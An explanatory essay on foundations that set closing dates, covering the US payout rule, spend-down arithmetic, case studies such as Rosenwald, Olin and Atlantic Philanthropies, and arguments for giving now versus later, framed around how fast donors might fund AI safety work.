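# Foundations that set a closing date, and what they show about pacing AI safety giving

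## What a foundation with a closing date is

A private foundation is a charity that gets most of its money from one donor, family or company and gives grants out of its own assets. The best-known American ones, such as Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie, invest a fortune, spend roughly what it earns and plan to operate indefinitely. A minority choose a closing year and spend everything by then. Julius Rosenwald, who made his money at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set a time limit on his fund in 1928, and it closed in 1948. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest in the world, plans to close in 2045.

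A foundation with twenty years left can spend far more each year than one that means to last forever, but it has to find good uses for the money sooner. Donors to AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, face a similar question about how fast to give. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to arrive within years, and think that money given after that may achieve little. They face a forecast deadline, a predicted date that no funder sets, whereas a foundation chooses its closing date and can plan its spending around it.

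### How an endowment pays for grants

A foundation's endowment is the pool of invested assets from which it pays its grants and running costs. The founding gift usually supplies nearly all of it. *Foundations*, Clotfelter's (1985) chapter on how American tax law treats foundations, reports that 2,618 large grantmaking foundations held $33.8 billion in assets in 1979. That year they received $478 million in new contributions, or 1.4% of assets, and made $1.9 billion in grants, or 5.6%, so investments had to cover the difference.

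The payout rate is the share of its assets that a foundation spends in a year. If a foundation earns a real return (the return after inflation) of 5% and pays out 5%, the endowment keeps its purchasing power and the foundation can go on indefinitely. If it pays out more than it earns, the endowment shrinks. Returns vary from year to year, so many perpetual foundations set their spending as a percentage of average assets over the past two or three years, which protects their grantees from the worst market swings. Mintz and Hagle explain this practice in *Perpetuity or Bust*, a guide for boards from the MacArthur Foundation's legal office.

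### Where the 5% rule comes from

Until 1969 no American law required foundations to spend anything. A donor could deduct a gift from taxable income at once, while charities might wait decades for the money. Clotfelter reproduces a Treasury survey in which about 9% of private foundations gave away 1% or less of their book assets in 1962, and another 10% gave between 1% and 3%. Nearly half gave more than 10%, most often the smallest foundations, but those that gave little drew the attention. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*, the Treasury's 1965 report on foundations proposed that they pay out all their income within a year.

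Congress went further in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which required a foundation to pay out its actual investment income or 6% of its investment assets, whichever was greater. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, a history from a donors' association that opposes higher payout requirements, traces the 6% to an expected 8% return minus 2% inflation. Real returns turned out to be negative over the 1970s, and Congress cut the rate to 5% in 1976. In 1981 it dropped the test based on actual income.

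The Philanthropy Roundtable also blames the payout rule for the end of almost 5,000 foundations, about 15% of the total, in the five years after the act. The rule was probably not the only cause, because the same act taxed foundations' investment income, banned most dealings between a foundation and its donors, and capped the share of a company that a foundation and its donors could hold. Any of these might have persuaded a family to close its foundation.

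The present rule, in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015), requires a foundation to distribute 5% of the market value of its investments each year, net of any debt it took on to buy them. Offices and other property that it uses directly for its charitable work do not count as investments. Reasonable administrative costs count towards the 5% along with grants, so a foundation can meet the rule while granting somewhat less than 5%. A foundation with $10 million in investments may first set aside 1.5% as a cash allowance. It then owes 5% of the remaining $9.85 million, or $492,500, less the tax on its investment income, and has until the end of the following year to distribute it. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* lists a 30% tax on any shortfall, and a further 100% tax if the foundation does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of a notice.

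The 5% rule sets a minimum and no maximum, so a foundation that wants to close can give away everything it has. It needs no special legal status, and neither the United States nor Canada offers one, as Mossu and Grant-Poitras (2025) note in their literature review, *Limited-life foundations*. French law makes founders choose at the outset between a permanent endowment and one that can be spent down, while American law leaves the choice to the foundation. In 1969 the US Senate considered and rejected a mandatory limit on foundation lifespans, which Clotfelter gives as forty years and Mintz and Hagle as twenty-five.

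### Perpetual, limited-life and undecided

A limited-life foundation has decided to spend all its assets and close, whereas a perpetual foundation keeps its spending low enough to last indefinitely. Deliberately spending the whole endowment is called a spend-down, and the date the foundation plans to close is its closing date or sunset date. Usage is not quite settled. Mossu and Grant-Poitras use "spend-down" for any period of spending above income, which a perpetual foundation may also go through, and reserve "spend-out" for deliberately spending everything.

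Some closing dates are firm and others are outer limits. A donor may ask the trustees to finish within twenty-five years of the donor's death, which leaves them free to finish early. The Robina Foundation in Minnesota had a policy to close in 2025 unless its board found programmes that justified spending the money sooner. In 2016 it made large grants to sustain work it already supported, and 2020 became a possible closing date.

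Many foundations have not chosen between a limited life and perpetuity. Some have never discussed it, and others return to the question every few years. *Limited Life Foundations* (Ostrower 2009), an Urban Institute study, followed ten foundations that had called themselves undecided in a 2003 survey. Five years later, three had chosen a limited life, three had chosen perpetuity and two were still undecided. The other two had decided to spend down part of their endowments and either keep the rest in perpetuity or decide about it later.

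In a 2008 survey of family foundations, about three-quarters of those with a limited life had adopted it after their founding, a median of 13 years later (Renz and Wolcheck, 2009, *Perpetuity or Limited Lifespan*). So a foundation that sets a closing date often already has staff, long-standing grantees and a portfolio designed for a permanent institution.

### How common closing dates are

About one in ten larger American foundations plans to close, according to *A Date Certain* (Loh and Buteau, 2017), a study for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises and surveys funders. Older surveys gave similar figures. A survey of 435 foundations in the early 1980s put the share at 10%, and Ostrower found 8% among 850 foundations with paid staff in 2003. Renz and Wolcheck found that, of 1,074 family foundations in 2008, 11.6% had a limited life, 62.9% were perpetual and 25.4% were undecided.

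The share of foundations planning to close varied widely in the 2008 survey. It was 16% among those with a living founder and 5% among those whose founder had died. Among foundations from before 1950 it was 1%, and among those from the 1990s almost 16%. Ostrower warns against reading a trend into the ages, because foundations that close drop out of later surveys, so the old ones left to answer are bound to be mostly perpetual.

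The newest count, the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024), found that 13% of the 524 family foundations it surveyed in 2024 had a limited life, up from 9% in both earlier rounds, which gathered data in 2014 and 2019. A four-point rise between samples of about 500 is close to what chance could produce. The center also changed how it recruited respondents, taking the 6,000 largest family foundations in a national database and adding its own contact list. The growth is plausible, but 13% is still a small minority. The survey gives stronger evidence that many foundations haven't settled the question. In 2024, 26% revisited it periodically and 32% had made no decision, for a total of 58%, about twice the 28% that had decided on perpetuity.

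Closing dates look far more important when measured in money, because of the Gates Foundation. Bridgespan, a consultancy to nonprofits and donors, calculated in *Six Pathways to Enduring Results* that foundations planning to spend down held 24% of the assets of the 50 largest American foundations in 2010, up from 5% in 1960. Gopal's *Foundations' Sunsetting* (2014) repeated the calculation without the Gates Foundation, which had about $37 billion in 2010 and already planned to close eventually. The share fell to about 4%, roughly the 1960 level. The 24% figure accurately describes who held the money in 2010, but it is very weak evidence that large foundations in general were moving toward closing dates.

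A typical limited-life foundation is much smaller than the Gates Foundation. Bridgespan's *Highlights from analysis of 52 US-based foundations* covers foundations that had spent down or announced a plan to do so since 2000. Their median assets were $63 million when they decided to spend down, and their median time frame was ten years.

### What a closing date does to annual spending

Suppose a foundation has an endowment E, earns a real return r each year, and wants to spend the same amount S at the end of every year until nothing remains after T years. Each year the endowment grows by a factor of 1 + r and then falls by S. For the last payment to empty the account exactly, E must equal the present value of all T payments:

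E = S × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

Solving for S gives the level amount the foundation can spend:

S = E × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

As T grows, the term (1 + r)^−T shrinks towards zero and S approaches E × r, which is the perpetual foundation's rule of spending only the real return. For an endowment of $1 billion, in constant dollars:

| Years to closing | Spending a year at a 5% real return | Total spent at 5% | Spending a year at a 3% real return |
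|---|---|---|---|
| Never closes | $50 million | No limit | $30 million |
| 20 | $80 million | $1.60 billion | $67 million |
| 10 | $130 million | $1.30 billion | $117 million |
| 5 | $231 million | $1.15 billion | $218 million |

Closing after twenty years raises a foundation's annual spending by 60%. Closing after ten years multiplies it by 2.6, and after five years by 4.6. The foundation spends less in total, because its money has less time to earn returns. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much good a dollar does now compared with later, which the formula doesn't measure.

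The last column shows how much each plan depends on investment returns. If the real return turns out to be 3% instead of 5%, a perpetual foundation must cut its spending by 40%. A foundation with twenty years left must cut by 16%, and one with five years left by about 5%, because it mostly spends money it already has.

Level spending also means a rising payout rate. A foundation on the twenty-year plan starts by spending 8% of its assets a year. Halfway through, it still holds about $620 million, and the same $80 million is now 13% of its assets. With five years to go, it is 23%. A foundation that means to close has to plan its spending in dollars and towards a date, because if it spent a fixed percentage, even a high one, each year's payment would shrink along with the endowment and the balance would never reach zero.

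Real foundations depart from the formula. The Aaron Diamond Foundation in New York set out to spend everything in ten years and put most of it into AIDS research. According to the account that Mossu and Grant-Poitras cite, it averaged $20 to $25 million a year, between three and four times the legal minimum of about $6 million. The formula's multiple for ten years is 2.6, but that assumes a steady 5% return and no new gifts. A foundation can spend more if it earns higher returns or receives new gifts.

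### The main cases

Most of the evidence on how closing dates work in practice comes from seven foundations. The figures for their sizes can't be compared directly because some measure assets at one date, others measure grants over a foundation's lifetime, and none are adjusted for inflation.

| Foundation | Founded | Decision to close | Closing date | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenwald Fund | 1917 | 1928 | 1948 | $20 million in assets (1928) |
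| John M. Olin Foundation | 1953 | Before the donor's death in 1982 | 2005 | $370 million in lifetime grants |
| Atlantic Philanthropies | 1982 | 2002 | Last grants 2016, closed 2020 | More than $8 billion in lifetime grants |
| Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust | 1984 | At founding, under the donor's will | 1997 | $500 million in lifetime grants |
| AVI CHAI Foundation | 1984 | 2005 | 2019 | $457 million in assets (2015) |
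| S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation | 1957 | 2009 | 2020 | $383 million in assets (2015) |
| Gates Foundation | 2000 | 2025, for the present date | 2045 | $53 billion in assets (2022) |

The entries for AVI CHAI, which funded Jewish education, and Bechtel, a Californian funder of education and the environment, are based on Loh and Buteau. In *Limited Life Philanthropy*, Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, puts its own total at more than $8 billion. Before 2025, the Gates Foundation already planned to close twenty years after the deaths of Bill and Melinda Gates. The new decision replaced that limit with a calendar year.

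Rosenwald and Olin each set a limit of twenty-five years after the donor's death. Rosenwald died in 1932 and his fund closed in 1948, nine years before its limit. Olin's trustees closed theirs two years early. The seven foundations took, or plan to take, between 11 and a little over 20 years from decision to closing. Spending down over that long requires annual spending of roughly one and a half to two and a half times the perpetual level. None of the seven set out to empty a large endowment in five years.

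## The case for closing within the donor's generation

Julius Rosenwald criticised permanent endowments for almost twenty years before he put a time limit on his own foundation. In 1909 he warned an audience from Chicago's Jewish charities about organisations that had outlived their usefulness. In 1913 he told a meeting of social scientists that permanent endowments took money from urgent present needs to do the work of future generations. In *Should Foundations Live Forever?*, Wooster (1998) traces these statements and shares Rosenwald's view. Wooster thinks foundations should close within 25 years of the donor's death, though he would leave the choice to donors.

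Rosenwald set his terms at a board meeting in April 1928, when he also gave the Rosenwald Fund more stock in Sears, Roebuck. The trustees had to spend all of the fund's principal and income within 25 years of his death. He and the fund's new president, Edwin Embree, also decided that no other trustee could serve more than six years in a row. Newspapers across the country reported the news and magazines asked Rosenwald to explain himself, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, which his grandson Peter Ascoli adapted from a biography.

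### Rosenwald's two articles of 1929

Rosenwald's "The Burden of Wealth" appeared in the *Saturday Evening Post* in January 1929, and within days JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929), a bulletin from a Jewish news agency, reprinted long passages. Rosenwald gave two reasons against storing up money for use centuries later. Doing so implied a lack of confidence in later generations, whom he expected to be as humane and able as his own and capable of meeting their own needs. It would also carry the great fortunes of 1929 into the nation's affairs 500 or 1,000 years later. He also argued, on grounds of fairness, that the generation that helped to make a millionaire should be the one to profit from his generosity (quoted in Granat, 2003, *America's "Give While You Live" Philanthropist*).

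"Principles of Public Giving", in the *Atlantic Monthly* that May, gave more examples. One Oxford college had a fund that gave students half a loaf of bread a day. Bryan Mullanphy of St. Louis had left money for travellers heading west by covered wagon. The money sat unused once the railroad came, because his terms allowed no other purpose. Robert Randall had left his Manhattan farm as a home for retired sailors, and by 1929 it was worth over $30 million, far more than the sailors could need.

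Rosenwald blamed living trustees as well as dead donors. As a trustee of the University of Chicago, he had found his colleagues reluctant to touch the principal of its $43 million endowment, even to buy books or support research. He thought trustees grew more protective of the money as they aged. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation* reports that he also feared administrators would come to spend more on their own salaries than on charity. He argued that a bureaucracy was unlikely to grow up around a fund that had to spend everything within a generation.

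The obsolete charities are weak evidence for a closing date. All of them had narrow purposes, and a broader purpose or a more flexible law would have solved the problem. Rosenwald himself proposed changing the law so that trustees could redirect such funds. In a 1962 passage that Wooster quotes, the historian Daniel Boorstin argued that the big modern foundations have such general purposes that they can never become obsolete. Boorstin found this more worrying, since such a foundation never has an obvious reason to stop. His complaint is different from Rosenwald's, and the obsolete charities don't support it.

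Rosenwald's complaint about hoarding makes a better case for a fixed date. He also had a milder proposal, to let trustees spend up to 5 or 10% of the capital each year on top of the income, but permission to spend capital evidently doesn't lead trustees to spend all of it. Several donors of the period gave their trustees some freedom of this kind. Simon Guggenheim allowed his to spend principal in an emergency but hoped they would keep it intact. Edward Filene, the department-store owner who founded the Twentieth Century Fund, wrote that he did not want it to be perpetual, and gave his trustees full power to spend the principal from 1947. Both foundations were still operating when Wooster wrote in 1998, as were the Commonwealth Fund and the Sloan Foundation, which had similar clauses. Guggenheim's trustees were following his wishes, but Filene's had carried on despite his.

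The 5% payout rule has since stopped the worst hoarding, though trustees can still preserve the capital. Henry Pritchett, who ran the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, doubted that a closing date would stop trustees from hoarding. In a reply to Rosenwald in the *Atlantic Monthly*, he predicted that trustees with a deadline would make small grants in the early years and then have to give away much of the money in huge sums near the end.

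The evidence on bureaucracy is weaker. When the Rosenwald Fund closed in 1948, its trustees and officers felt that it had been more effective with a short life than it could have been as a permanent endowment, and that they had not had time to grow stale. Wooster takes this from the fund's history, which Embree co-wrote after twenty years as its president, so it is the fund's opinion of itself. The six-year term limit for trustees may have helped as much as the closing date, and a perpetual foundation can adopt that rule too.

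A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, wrote that he was less certain than Rosenwald that later generations would be as generous. Rosenwald was right about the total amount of money. He put the combined assets of fifty of the largest American foundations at nearly $1 billion in 1929. Fifty years later, the large foundations in Clotfelter's figures held $33.8 billion. Prices had roughly quadrupled and the second count covers far more foundations, but new fortunes had clearly continued to appear. Some of that $33.8 billion, though, was money that earlier donors had left in permanent endowments against Rosenwald's advice. A growing total also doesn't mean that new donors will support any particular cause, especially an unpopular one.

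### How Atlantic came to a closing date

Ascoli concludes that his grandfather's campaign had little real impact. Chuck Feeney, whose Atlantic Philanthropies became the largest foundation ever to spend all its money and close, modeled his giving on Andrew Carnegie's. *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010) draws on board papers and anonymous interviews with trustees, staff and grantees. Atlantic paid for the study through a grant to Duke University.

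Feeney gave Atlantic nearly all of his fortune in the mid-1980s, when he was in his fifties. He seldom explained his beliefs and preferred to hand people articles. He gave almost everyone who helped set up the foundation an 1889 essay by Carnegie, now part of *The Gospel of Wealth* (2017 edition). Carnegie held that the rich were only trustees of their wealth and should use it for the general good. He warned that executors often thwart the wishes of the dead, and that many bequests become monuments to the donor's folly. Feeney's version of this idea was "giving while living", meaning that a donor should give a fortune away in his own lifetime. Carnegie didn't quite manage this himself. He ran out of ideas before he ran out of money, as Wooster puts it, and the Carnegie Corporation has no closing date.

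For its first fifteen years, Atlantic had no rule about how long it should last. In 1997 Harvey Dale, its first chief executive, reminded the board that nothing required the foundation to last forever. Feeney didn't officially state his own preference until 1999, when he read a short statement at a board meeting. Atlantic's grants would come close to $400 million that year, and at that rate the endowment would run out in two or three decades. He proposed raising annual grants to $450 million and planning for a life of 20 to 30 years. The trustees liked the idea but took no vote, and Feeney didn't ask for one. One trustee told Proscio that a resolution was almost beside the point, because the grants they were already making would empty the endowment anyway.

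John Healy, who succeeded Dale in late 2001, thought the trustees needed to decide whether Atlantic should spend itself down. He told them that, according to the figures, it was already doing so, though it had never decided to. He argued that staff could work out that their jobs would end, and that grantees deserved honesty about how long the money would last. Healy also thought that a foundation with a limited life should work in fewer fields, so that it could achieve something significant in each before it closed. Some trustees resisted narrowing the work. One said that small grants in areas where Atlantic had never planned to work had sometimes had a tremendous effect.

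At a planning workshop in January 2002, the trustees picked six possible fields, later cut to four, and settled on a remaining life of 15 to 18 years, with grants ending in about 2016. Feeney had hoped for longer, but the investment projections would not support it. Healy liked to point out that even then the trustees passed no formal resolution.

Healy's warning was an argument for deciding openly, and it would have applied equally if the trustees had chosen to cut their grants and continue indefinitely. But a foundation that spends at Atlantic's rate can't stay undecided for long, because its endowment shrinks while the board deliberates.

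### The trustees' worries about perpetuity

Proscio sorts the trustees' concerns into four groups: future boards might drift from Feeney's purposes, the foundation might become rigid, Feeney would miss the satisfaction of seeing what his money achieved, and a permanent Atlantic would have to keep its annual grants small.

Dale called perpetual foundations "sclerotic". A foundation doesn't need to raise money and answers to almost nobody, so without a living donor to prod it, it can settle into mediocrity. Several trustees readily named foundations that they thought had done so. Proscio replies that other long-lived foundations haven't, arguably including Carnegie's own. A donor can't judge from a few examples on each side how likely this decline is.

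A closing date might put pressure on a foundation's staff to focus. Several of the leaders whom Loh and Buteau interviewed at 11 foundations with closing dates described a new sense of focus. Yossi Prager, who ran the AVI CHAI Foundation's North American work, said the date forced his colleagues to ask what they wanted to accomplish by a certain point. This benefit seems plausible, and a broad charter or a well-chosen board doesn't automatically bring it. However, these leaders were describing a policy they were carrying out, so one would expect them to say this.

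Donors can enjoy giving their money away during their lifetimes without setting a closing date for a foundation. Feeney told his biographer that giving while alive was more satisfying than waiting until death, and "a lot more fun". George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, said much the same in 1923 and gave away most of his fortune with one assistant and no foundation. A donor can also enjoy twenty years of large grants and leave the remainder as a permanent endowment. Rosenwald's terms did not serve this motive, since his trustees had up to 25 years after his death to finish spending the money.

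### Donor intent at Olin and AVI CHAI

The worry about drift that persuaded Atlantic's donor also persuaded John M. Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer. Olin was on the board of Cornell University in 1969 when armed students took over the student union. He turned his foundation to the defence of free enterprise and limited government, and recruited trustees and staff who shared that aim. Rosenwald had already influenced him by 1977, when Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board, complaining that its programmes showed little interest in, or understanding of, the business system that had created its wealth. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, by the Olin Foundation's executive director, James Piereson, Olin concluded that if this could happen with a member of the Ford family still on the board, it could certainly happen to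 his own foundation. So he told his fellow trustees, most of them business associates about a generation younger than he was, to spend everything within their working lifetimes.

Ford also warned in his letter that large institutions turn inward over time and shut out new thinking, a complaint that had little to do with politics. The Capital Research Center, a conservative research group, reprints the passage. The Atlantic trustees had the same worry about rigidity, and a foundation could become rigid even while following its donor's wishes exactly.

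Prager told Loh and Buteau that Zalman Bernstein, the founder of AVI CHAI, wanted his money spent by people who had known him and shared his values. Bernstein left no formal instruction to close when he died in 1999, but his trustees knew his preference and acted on it six years later. Lucille Markey, a racehorse owner with an oil fortune, limited her medical research trust to fifteen years for a similar reason. According to a biographer whom Wooster cites, she did not trust strangers to hand out her millions and wanted her chosen trustees to do it in their lifetimes.

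These donors used Rosenwald's time limit for nearly the opposite of his purpose. Much of what Rosenwald wrote in 1929 was about donors who controlled their money for too long, and he urged them to trust living trustees more. A limit of 25 years after death suited him because it ended the donor's influence. Olin feared the trustees who would come later, and the limit suited him because the money would be gone before his influence faded. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent* nevertheless presents the two men as having the same concern about what would happen to their money after they died.

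A closing date protects a donor's purposes by limiting how often the board has to replace its trustees. Each new trustee may read the mission a little differently, and after a few rounds of replacement nobody on the board has met the donor. Over 25 years, most of the trustees can still be people the donor picked. In the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *James Piereson*, Piereson said that because Olin's foundation had a time limit, its trustees never felt tempted to depart from his mission.

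A closing date can't help if a foundation drifts from its donor's intentions early on. Wooster describes a 1996 exchange in which Michael Joyce, then president of the Bradley Foundation, argued that some foundations adopt programmes almost as soon as they open that their founders would never have dreamt of, and that others push the donor out while he is still alive. Joyce denied that long-lived institutions must decay, and cited the Catholic Church and the US Congress as bodies that have kept to their founders' intentions. He advised donors to write down their wishes as explicitly as they could.

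AVI CHAI's experience partly bears him out. Bernstein chose his trustees for talent and independence of mind as well as commitment to the mission, according to Fleishman (2010), in *First Annual Report to The AVI CHAI Foundation*. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spend-down at the Avi Chai Foundation* adds that nearly all of them knew him personally. Yet the trustees almost never asked what Bernstein would have done, Prager recalls in the AVI CHAI Foundation's *Donor Intent* (2019). They based their decisions on the mission statement and the principles he had set out in his lifetime, and they speak cautiously about how well they have preserved his intent.

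The written statement guided much of AVI CHAI's daily work, and a perpetual foundation can have one too. The closing date meant that the people interpreting the statement had known its author. Because AVI CHAI had a clear mission, loyal trustees and a time limit, its history can't show how much each contributed. Feeney was in a weaker position because he disliked spelling out his principles and left his trustees wide latitude. Atlantic's short life had to make up for the lack of a detailed charter. The argument from donor intent is strongest for donors like him and like Olin, whose views later foundation professionals might well reject however clearly he had written them down.

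### Bechtel's argument about later needs

Stephen Bechtel, Jr. gave his board a different reason in a letter in 2008, the year before his foundation chose to close. He wrote that it should concentrate on the charitable needs that seemed most pressing in the near term and let future donors determine the greatest needs of their own time. His daughter Lauren Dachs, the foundation's president, described this to Loh and Buteau as a question of how clearly her father, or anyone, could see the future. Bernstein had reasoned the same way and was confident that new foundations would appear.

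A donor in 2008 can't know what people will need in 2080, which is a good reason to write a broad charter but not, on its own, to set a closing date. The trustees of a perpetual foundation will be able to see those needs when 2080 comes, and can respond if the charter lets them. John D. Rockefeller's attorney, Starr Murphy, made this point to a Senate committee in 1911 while defending a bill to create a Rockefeller Foundation with no time limit. He said that living men, who knew the needs of their own day, should choose where the money went, because they would always be wiser than a man long dead.

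Bechtel's argument supports a closing date only if future donors will choose better than the future trustees of an old foundation. Rosenwald gave a reason to expect this when he claimed that trustees become timid and protective with age. He may have been right, but his claim is about how institutions age, and a donor with perfect foresight would have the same reason to worry.

### Larger grants in the near term

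Dachs said that the potential for impact had mattered more to the Bechtel board than the question of foresight. The potential for impact was also the most common reason for closing among the 11 foundations that Loh and Buteau studied. The original donor made or initiated the decision at seven of them. At the John Merck Fund, later generations of the founder's family made the decision after a split had left the fund with half its former assets. They could have halved the grants and continued indefinitely, but they chose to keep the grants at their old level and close.

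The last of the Atlantic trustees' worries was that a perpetual foundation would limit how much they could spend. By the end of the 1990s Atlantic was spending 10% of its endowment a year, and sometimes more, because Feeney and his colleagues kept finding large projects they wanted to support, such as research institutions in Ireland and health centres in Vietnam. A perpetual foundation can make one very large grant and live with a smaller endowment afterwards, but it can't keep spending at that rate. Of all the reasons for closing, this one is the most closely tied to a short life, because neither a living donor nor a well-written charter can make that rate of spending sustainable.

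The arithmetic doesn't prove that spending more now does more good. One Atlantic trustee admitted to Proscio that nobody had shown with evidence that a big grant today is worth more than five smaller ones in the future. The trustee said it depends on what the grant is for and what changes it leads to. The trustee still favoured closing, because it let Atlantic put a huge share of its money into a problem that looked ripe for progress, which perpetuity would have ruled out. The trustee said that whether Atlantic chose wisely was "a separate question".

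Piereson writes that several of the Olin Foundation's most important accomplishments could only have come from its aggressive spending, which reached about 20% of assets a year. He was in a good position to know what the spending achieved, but he couldn't compare the results with those of slower spending. In two surveys that Loh and Buteau cite, however, only one in six foundation chief executives saw substantial promise in spending down as a way to increase impact. In the 2016 survey, it ranked 23rd out of 24 practices. Most large foundations are perpetual, so few of these executives had tried spending down, and a closing date would eventually have ended their jobs.

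Rosenwald counted 25 years from his own death, Olin's trustees planned around their ages and the length of their careers, and Atlantic's board calculated how long its endowment could support the grants it wanted to make. None of them chose a date by predicting an event. Olin himself came closest to a forecast, though he never named a year by which free enterprise would be safe or lost. He wanted to protect his intent and to influence the economic and political thinking of his own time, and he saw little sense in a perpetual foundation if nobody could correct the severe problems he saw around him. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* adds that he feared tighter government regulation of foundations after the 1969 tax act.

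## The case for a permanent endowment or an open date

In 2020, some critics of American foundations asked Congress to make foundations double their payout for at least three years because of the pandemic. Larry Kramer, then president of the permanently endowed Hewlett Foundation, explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review why a foundation might reasonably refuse. His essay, *Foundation Payout Policy in Economic Crises*, also defends the permanent endowment.

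Kramer agrees that a funder can nearly always do more good this year by spending more this year, but he asks whether it would do more good overall, given the grants it could no longer make later. He thinks spending down may suit problems that money can solve permanently, such as a disease that needs a vaccine. Poverty, racism and climate change are different, he argues, because they keep changing as people try to deal with them, and nobody solves them outright. Funders make progress on these problems by trying something, learning from the result and trying again, and sometimes they have to keep paying just to maintain earlier gains.

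Hewlett has worked on the environment for more than fifty years, aiming to protect half of the North American West. Kramer counts as many setbacks as victories, and he credits the progress to the experience, reputation and relationships that Hewlett built by staying while other funders came and went. He may be right, but he was judging his own foundation, as Piereson was at Olin.

Phil Buchanan, the president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, writes in *A Call for Higher Payout from a Believer in Perpetual Foundations* (2026) that his nonprofit has gained both from funders who stayed for decades and from large one-off gifts, and that he wouldn't want to depend on either kind alone. He also thinks long-lived foundations have more influence when they push back against government overreach, and names three that have done so, all clients of his center. Romanita Hairston, who runs the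 perpetual M.J. Murdock Charitable Trust, would match a foundation's lifespan to its purpose. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Should Every Foundation Sunset?*, she suggests that building research capacity or supporting democratic institutions might call for a funder that lasts.

A permanent endowment also keeps money available for needs that nobody has identified yet. Kramer points to the 1960s and 1970s, when Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford supported the civil rights movement, the Green Revolution in farming and the preschool programme Head Start. If they had spent everything during the Depression, they could have done none of this. The example is good, but it leaves out what the same money might have done in the 1930s.

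Kramer is less persuasive on the Rosenwald Fund. The fund helped build nearly 5,000 rural schools for Black children, all of which later closed. Kramer wonders whether building fewer at a time and supporting them for longer might have saved them. But the fund stopped building schools in 1932, sixteen years before it closed, so its closing date can explain only part of what happened.

### Whether new donors will replace the old ones

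Rosenwald expected later generations to provide for themselves, and the growth in American foundations' assets since 2001 again supports his view. According to Buchanan, those assets rose from about $440 billion in 2001 to more than $1.8 trillion at the end of 2025, well over double after inflation.

Kramer answers that nearly all the big new funders say they plan to spend down, so the supply of money in fifty years may depend on fortunes that nobody has made yet, and great fortunes have tended to come in bursts. He also argues that a new donor brings money without the old foundation's knowledge of a field. Losing that knowledge matters most where a field has only one or two serious funders. If the only funder of an obscure field closes, a new donor may not appear, and one that does may have to start again, whereas medical research has many other funders who know the field.

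### A grant now against a larger grant later

Kramer's question can be put as a formula. Let r be the real return on the endowment and c the yearly rise, after inflation, in the cost of doing a given amount of good. Let g be the rate at which the good done by a grant grows each year after the foundation makes it. A dollar invested for T years becomes (1 + r)^T dollars, but each of those dollars does less good by a factor of (1 + c)^T. Over the same period, the good done by a dollar granted today grows by (1 + g)^T. Giving now wins if

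1 + g > (1 + r) / (1 + c)

or, roughly, if g is greater than r − c.

Suppose a foundation has $1 million and can train 100 nurses today at $10,000 each. It could instead invest the money for twenty years at a real return of 5% and have $2.65 million. The number of nurses it could train then would depend on how the cost of training had changed.

| Cost of training, after inflation | Cost per nurse in 20 years | Nurses trained by waiting | Growth (g) needed for giving now to win |
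|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 2% a year | $6,700 | 397 | More than 7.1% a year |
| Rises 2% a year | $14,900 | 179 | More than 2.9% a year |
| Rises 6% a year | $32,100 | 83 | None |

If the first 100 nurses do their jobs and have no wider effect, g is zero, and waiting is better in the first two rows. If they train others, who train others in turn, g might be high enough to make giving now better. The table assumes that a nurse in twenty years is worth as much as a nurse today. It also assumes that the money is safe. If there is a 1% chance each year that a war, a bad board or a change in the law diverts it, the annual return on waiting is roughly another percentage point lower.

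Of these inputs, only the investment return has a long record, and past returns don't guarantee future ones. A foundation can track the cost of training a nurse, but there is no price index for reducing racism. Nobody can measure g for most grants, because that would require tracing a grant's effects for decades and comparing them with what would have happened without it. The chance that the money will eventually stop serving its intended purpose is also a guess.

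Jansen and Katz, two McKinsey consultants, argued for faster giving in *For Nonprofits, Time Is Money* (2002), using the method companies use to value investments. They assumed that grants earn society 15% a year while endowments earn 10%. Michael Klausner, a law professor at Stanford, criticized their calculation in *When Time Isn't Money*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. On their figures, a foundation should give everything away at once, but if grants earned 9.9%, it should never give anything. The 15% came from seven nonprofits that ran job-training businesses, and Klausner saw no reason to think that an opera house or a soup kitchen would match it, or that any grant could sustain it for fifty years.

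He also objected that the method counts people for less just because they live later. A soup kitchen that serves three meals a day for a year, about half a century from now, is worth one and a half meals today under this method. Klausner still thought early spending could be better for everyone where delay raises the cost, as when a foundation wants to preserve open land before somebody builds on it. He would also favour spending now if later generations were likely to be richer.

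### Patient philanthropy

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks donors should consider investing their money for longer than a human lifetime, perhaps for centuries, before giving it away. He made this case in an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

Trammell's main argument is that r usually exceeds c because people are impatient. Suppose investments return 6% a year (r), and the cost of making someone better off by a given amount rises 4% a year (c) because people are getting richer. He attributes the remaining 2% to impatience, since people demand extra to put off a benefit and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who values benefits equally whenever they occur can gain that 2% a year by waiting. Land prices show the same pattern: a hundred-year lease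 costs about 90% of the price of owning a plot outright, so a patient buyer can get ownership after the first century for the other 10%.

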